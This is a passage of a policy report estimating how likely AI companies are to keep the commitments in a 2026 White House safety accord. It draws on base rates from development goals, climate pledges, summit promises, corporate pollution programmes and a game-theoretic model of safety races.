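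Companies may keep to the accord even if, as critics complain, nobody will punish them for breaking it. The government has other ways to hurt AI companies, and after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, a company may prefer to stay on good terms with the task force. But the same administration says it does not want to regulate, so companies may doubt that it would use such powers over a late audit.

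An industry body could provide some of the missing enforcement. Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have one, which can fine members and bar them from the business. It works largely because the law requires most brokers to join, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body that tried to fine it.

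The signatories and the White House also disagree about what the accord is for. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and the text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job was done. If Congress took the same view, the accord could delay a law that requires more, and the companies would lose one reason to keep their promises.

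For now the threat of a law seems to be growing. Democrats will control the Congress that convenes in January, between the accord's two deadlines, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has asked legislators to create a separate AI regulator. Companies that want to show self-regulation works have a strong reason to meet these first deadlines, but they will have less reason to welcome a critical audit later in the year, particularly if Congress has moved on by then.

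## How the cases compare and what they imply for AI commitments

None of the accord's deadlines has passed, so we can only estimate what its signatories will do from other promises. The table compares the accord with the eight other cases. Researchers counted different things in each case. Where parties promised outcomes, the follow-through column shows how far those outcomes were achieved.

| Case | Kind of promise | Deadline | Who reports | Who checks | Money attached | Cost of breach | Follow-through | Evidence of effect |
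|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Development Goals | Outcome | Mostly 2015 | Governments and UN agencies | Statisticians | Large funds for some health goals | Criticism | 4 of 10 main targets met | Child survival improved faster; cause disputed |
| Sustainable Development Goals | Outcome; disclosure | 2030; none for reviews | Governments | Nobody officially | Little sign of new money | Criticism | 15% of targets on track; 97% of UN members have reported | Mostly changes in language |
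| Aid and climate finance | Payment | Varies by pledge | Donors | OECD | The promise is the money | Criticism | 12% of donors gave 0.7% in 2025; about 60% of the Gleneagles increase | Perhaps a fifth of the new Gleneagles money |
| Paris climate pledges | Outcome; disclosure | Every five years | Governments | Experts and other governments | For some poorer countries | Criticism | New pledges: 6% on time, 86% within 21 months | Plausible but unmeasured |
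| G7 and G20 promises | Mostly practice | Often none | Governments | Outside researchers | Sometimes | A low score | 62% (G7) and 54% (G20) fully kept | The scores can't show it |
| Corporate environmental programmes | Practice; emission cuts | 1995 for 33/50 | Companies | Auditors, in some programmes | None | Rarely expulsion | 76% of measurable 33/50 pledges met | Fewer accidents; no clear fall in pollution |
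| White House 2023 and G7 code | Practice; disclosure | None in 2023; cut-off dates for the code | Companies | Outside researchers | None | Criticism | 53% of indicators; 92% of promised first reports | Unmeasured |
| Seoul commitments | Disclosure; practice; restraint | February 2025 | Companies | Outside groups | None | Criticism | 60% published a framework; 4 of 4 leading companies weakened promises to pause | Several frameworks appeared just before the deadline |
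| White House accord 2026 | Mostly practice | December 2026 and January 2027 | Not settled | Auditors the companies hire | None | Unclear | Not yet due | Too early |

How much a promise required explains these results better than whether a government or a company made it. Between 60 and 97 percent of parties eventually published the documents they had promised. For promises of activities or modest cuts, fulfillment rates ranged from about 40 percent for the 2023 promises about practices to 76 percent for the measurable 33/50 pledges. Few parties kept promises that required a large sacrifice. Only four of 34 donors gave 0.7 percent of their income in aid in 2025, and neither the European Union nor Australia moved to its deeper conditional climate target. None of the four leading AI companies left its promise to pause intact.

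### Reporting

Nearly all the cases included some self-reporting. Among AI companies, the 2023 commitments had no reporting system, and companies satisfied about half the indicators. The G7 code had one, and 12 of 13 companies filed the reports they had promised. The higher rate doesn't show that reporting made any company test its models more carefully, because filing the report was itself the promise. The G20's self-monitored promises also scored well, but there were only four of them.

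Reporting was most useful when a law required comparable figures from everyone, as with American factories' toxic releases. Even then, the figures mainly let researchers discover that Responsible Care wasn't working.

Self-reporting can also miss the most serious violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections and relies on states to share information. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the convention, and the outside world found out from defectors. The United States rejected one proposed inspection method because it might expose companies' proprietary information, an objection AI companies can also make.

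*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the international AI summits have a permanent secretariat, which would ask companies between meetings whether they were keeping their commitments. The easiest check would be whether companies had published the documents they promised. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not, including all three Chinese companies. A reminder might have led some of them to publish, but it would probably do little for promises that require more than publishing a document.

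### Peer review and inspection

Outside review has a better record than self-reporting, mainly where a bad result could be expensive. Governments changed their laws after poor grades on money laundering and human trafficking, when they feared losing bank lending or American aid. Britain replaced its bribery law after repeated visits from examiners. But reviewers urged donors for decades to give more aid, with little success, and outside audits of chemical plants had no detectable effect on pollution.

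Other factors could also explain the successes, since the bribery rules come from a binding treaty and British reformers already wanted a new law. The climate experiment, which did have a comparison group, found only weak evidence that review raised contributions.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and they credit the inspectors who monitor nuclear and chemical materials. Their cases also show the limits of verification. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022, although a treaty required them. No treaty requires Anthropic to give METR access, so that access should be easier to end.

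Company insiders may therefore matter as much as inspectors. In the Paris Declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, policymakers promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. These channels would help most in the United States, where all six of the accord's signatories are based, but the US government did not sign the declaration.

A government reviewer also needs some independence from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that centre judged compliance with the accord, it would be assessing an agreement that the White House had negotiated.

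### Funding

Progress was mostly faster on promises with large dedicated funds, such as the health goals and the Montreal Protocol, though proven remedies also helped. The funding mattered most where governments were willing to act but couldn't afford to.

Since leading AI companies can usually pay for their safety commitments, funding adds nothing to the estimates below. A reward might still make them more willing to keep those commitments. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies attract members by helping them with peaceful uses of the technology. A government could similarly favour AI companies with good audit results when it awards contracts, though companies might then look for lenient auditors.

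### Differences between governments and AI companies

AI companies have more direct control over whether they test a model or publish a policy than governments have over child mortality. This should make companies more likely to keep promises about disclosure and practice. It also makes the 40 percent success rate of the Millennium goals, and the 15 percent of current UN targets on track, poor guides to how often AI companies will keep their commitments.

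Competition, by contrast, should make AI companies less likely to keep their commitments. Poor countries often missed targets because they lacked money or trained staff, whereas a rich AI company's reason for breaking a promise is more likely to be that keeping it would help a rival. The effect should be small for commitments to produce documents, larger for expensive practices and largest for restraint.

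Climate policy is the closest older case in this respect. Perlo (2025) notes in *After Paris* that American politicians objected to the Kyoto Protocol because it would have limited US emissions but not China's. He adds that the national security rivalry is sharper in AI than in climate policy, and that a few countries control most of the advanced computing power. The rivalry makes restraint less likely. The concentration of computing power could make a joint agreement easier to monitor, but it does little to support a promise that one company makes alone.

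AI companies also work on much shorter timescales. The main Millennium targets ran for fifteen years, and Perlo counts 21 years of climate conferences before the Paris Agreement. By contrast, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's scaling policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A deadline a few weeks away is easier to meet because the people who set it are still in charge. A promise about a future model is less reliable because the company may rewrite its policy before that model exists.

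Companies face some legal risks that governments don't. Wildeford explains that when courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most developers start using outside testers, one that doesn't could find it harder to defend itself after an accident. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is unclear. These risks should make companies slightly more likely to keep their commitments, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

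Federal enforcement looks less likely. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors after the accord, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

### A model of safety promises in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models how competition might affect such promises. Two teams race to develop a technology, and each either always works safely or always cuts corners. Working safely costs c per round and proceeds at speed 1, while cutting corners costs nothing extra and proceeds at a faster speed, s. A team that works safely needs about W rounds to finish. The teams share an income of b each round, and the winner gets a prize, B. With probability p, a team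 that cuts corners suffers a disaster and loses everything it gained.

The average payoffs per round are:

- both safe: B/(2W) + b/2 − c
- safe against an unsafe rival: b/(s + 1) − c
- unsafe against a safe rival: (1 − p) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)]
- both unsafe: (1 − p) × [sB/(2W) + b/2]

Han and colleagues mostly used a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5. One team's payoffs with a 60 percent risk of disaster are as follows.

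| | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Team cuts corners | 61.0 | 30.8 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. When the prize is large, private and collective interests conflict if

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s),

which here means a risk between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, teams tend to choose safety without an agreement. Below it, both gain more by taking the risk.

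Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a team that refuses can cut corners without punishment. If one team accepts and then cheats, the other can slow it down, but doing so slows its own work too. In simulations of 100 players who tended to copy successful strategies, these agreements made safe work more common in much of the range where the two interests conflict. They also left teams free to take risks when the danger was low, whereas punishing all unsafe work discouraged risks that would have benefited both teams.

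The result depends on punishment slowing the cheater a lot and the punisher only a little. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punisher's own speed falls from 1 to 0.7, the punisher stays ahead. If the punisher's speed falls to 0, some teams prosper by signing the agreement and ignoring it. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results, but weaker penalties protected safety less.

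In the published version, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) describe such binding, punishable commitments as closer to law than to ordinary voluntary rules. The model therefore supports pledges with penalties, which current AI pledges mostly lack. The version of the model with costly punishment fits current pledges better.

The model also assumes that each team can see when the other cheats, which is hard when safety tests are private. It counts a disaster only as a loss to the careless team. Its finding that both teams should sometimes take risks therefore leaves out harm to the public and can't show how much risk society should accept.

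At intermediate levels of risk, the most successful teams in the model work safely only if their rivals make the same promise. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly makes some delays depend on competitors' safeguards, but Anthropic cannot slow down a competitor that cheats.

### From base rates to estimates

The ranges below are this report's own estimates based on these cases, not figures from a study. Each is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true rate.

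The disclosure forecast is the probability that a company publishes a promised document within a year of the deadline. The comparable rates for governments are 72 percent for climate transparency reports, 86 percent for new climate pledges and 97 percent for voluntary reviews, although some of these governments took nearly two years or had no deadline. These rates suggest a starting range of 70–95 percent for companies. The range excludes the Montreal Protocol's early reporting rate of about half because many of those governments lacked the technical means to report.

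For practice promises, the estimate is the probability that a company carries out the promised activity in substance. The starting range of 45–75 percent is rounded from the 33/50 programme's 46 to 76 percent, which varies depending on whether the count includes pledges nobody could measure. The G7 and G20 rates fall within the starting range. The adjustments, in percentage points, are rough judgments.

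| Feature of AI commitments | Disclosure | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Companies control the result and can afford it | +5 | +10 |
| Spending on safety can help a rival | −5 | −10 |
| Less official follow-up than at the UN or G7 | −5 | −5 |
| Companies can rewrite their policies within months | 0 | −5 |
| Outside funding | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −5 | −10 |

This gives an initial range of 65–90 percent for disclosure. Only 60 percent of the Seoul signatories had a framework by late 2025, so the final range is 60–90 percent. Companies kept their promise under the G7 code more reliably, but it was easier to keep.

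The adjusted range for practice promises is 35–65 percent. In the 2023 scorecard, companies earned about 40 percent of the points for their practices. That figure may be too low, because companies that stayed silent got no credit, or too high, because a hurried test could earn the same point as a thorough one. These errors push in opposite directions, so the range stays the same.

Outsiders will be able to confirm far fewer promises about company practices. Excluding content marking, companies had fully documented only 8 percent of their 2023 commitments. Outside evaluators now have better access to at least two companies, so a reasonable estimate is that outsiders will be able to confirm 10–35 percent of future promises of this kind.

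### Short delays and indefinite pauses

The estimated chance that a leading company delays a release when its own tests find a serious fault is 40–75 percent. The estimate starts from the 35–65 percent range for practices because a short safety delay hurts a company much less than an indefinite pause. It then adds 10 points because a serious known fault can also harm the company itself, through lawsuits or a government order to withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in late 2026, but nobody knows how often companies find serious faults and release the model anyway, so the range starts at 40 percent rather than 45.

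An indefinite pause needs a separate calculation. Suppose a company has promised to stop development if one of its models becomes too dangerous, and one does while rivals continue developing theirs. The promise works only if it is still in force and the company admits that the model is too dangerous, then stops.

All four leading companies weakened their promises within a few years. A simple rule for small samples, (kept + 1) ÷ (total + 2), gives

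(0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 17 percent

as the chance that a similar promise survives. The four companies faced the same competition, so they provide less information than four independent cases would. A range of 10–30 percent allows for this.

There is even less evidence for the other two steps. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards in 2025 when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but later removed another threshold just as it was becoming relevant. The reviewers in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and often don't make clear who has the final decision. A reasonable guess is 30–60 percent for admitting that the condition has been met, and the same for stopping after that. Multiplying the lowest and then the highest values gives

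0.10 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.9 percent

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 10.8 percent.

The estimated chance that a company will pause alone, under its own promise, is therefore about 1–10 percent. A pause that a government orders, or that several companies make together on verifiable terms, could be much more likely.

| Kind of promise | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishes the document within a year of the deadline | 60–90% |
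| Practice | Carries out the activity in substance | 35–65% |
| Practice | Outsiders can confirm the whole promise | 10–35% |
| Restraint | Delays a release over a serious known fault | 40–75% |
| Restraint | Stops development indefinitely while rivals continue | 1–10% |

### The December and January deadlines

The accord's signatories are more reliable than AI companies in general, at least at producing safety documents. All six appear on METR's list of developers with a safety framework. Five of them signed the original Seoul commitments, and four of those five published a framework by the deadline, while xAI had only a draft. Under the G7 code, 12 of 13 companies reported in the first batch. These results suggest a starting estimate of about 80–92 percent for the chance that a simple promise with a near deadline will be kept.

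The accord's promises should be a little harder to keep because most of them require more than a document. In late 2025, seven of the twelve companies with frameworks scored zero for internal audit in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and most scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, so some signatories may be starting almost from nothing. On the other hand, the companies agreed to the dates only weeks in advance, and the White House is watching whether they meet them.

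For a typical signatory, the middle column of the table gives the chance that the company or the White House announces that the company met the deadline. The last column gives the chance that published evidence will confirm this by the end of March 2027.

| Promise | Announced as kept on time | Confirmed by published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team, 31 December | 85–97% | 10–30% |
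| External auditor, 31 December | 70–92% | 45–75% |
| Roadmap for safety controls, 31 December | 70–90% | 70–90% |
| Minimum internal standards, 31 January | 70–92% | 20–45% |
| Board committee meeting, 31 January | 55–85% | 15–40% |

The roadmap has the same range in both columns because the promise is to announce it. An auditor can confirm that a company has hired it, but a company can create a team or adopt standards without publishing anything about them. The range for the board meeting is lower because the companies promised only to aim for one, but the estimate is for an actual meeting.

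All six companies are less likely to meet a deadline than any one of them. If each had an 85 percent chance, independently of the others, the chance that all six succeeded would be

0.85⁶ = 38 percent.

The six face the same political pressure, so they are more likely to succeed or fail together than this assumes. A fair range for the probability that all six announce minimum standards by 31 January is 30–60 percent.

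These estimates cover only the first steps, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is perhaps a 10–30 percent chance that the public will be able to read an auditor's findings about any of the four signatories other than Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of June 2027. I exclude those two because their existing evaluators can already publish. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. Such a review, if published, would be much better evidence than the name of an auditor.

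### Why the ranges are wide

There are few cases to learn from. Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories (63 percent) had fully or partly met the commitments by the deadline. Even if those companies were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 39 to 82 percent. The sample wasn't random, because governments invited well-known companies that were willing to sign.

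The scores also measure different things. The Toronto researchers' averages give half credit for partial compliance, the EPA compared pounds of chemicals, and Wang and colleagues counted what companies disclosed. Using only full compliance from the G7 and G20 makes the rates easier to compare, but a fully kept summit promise may still have required much less than a thorough safety test. Treating all these rates as comparable could easily shift an estimate by ten points.

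None of the AI cases has a good comparison group, so these ranges apply only to how many pledges companies keep and can't show whether the pledges make AI safer. The share of pledges that change what a company does is probably smaller than the share it keeps, because companies would have done some of these things anyway.
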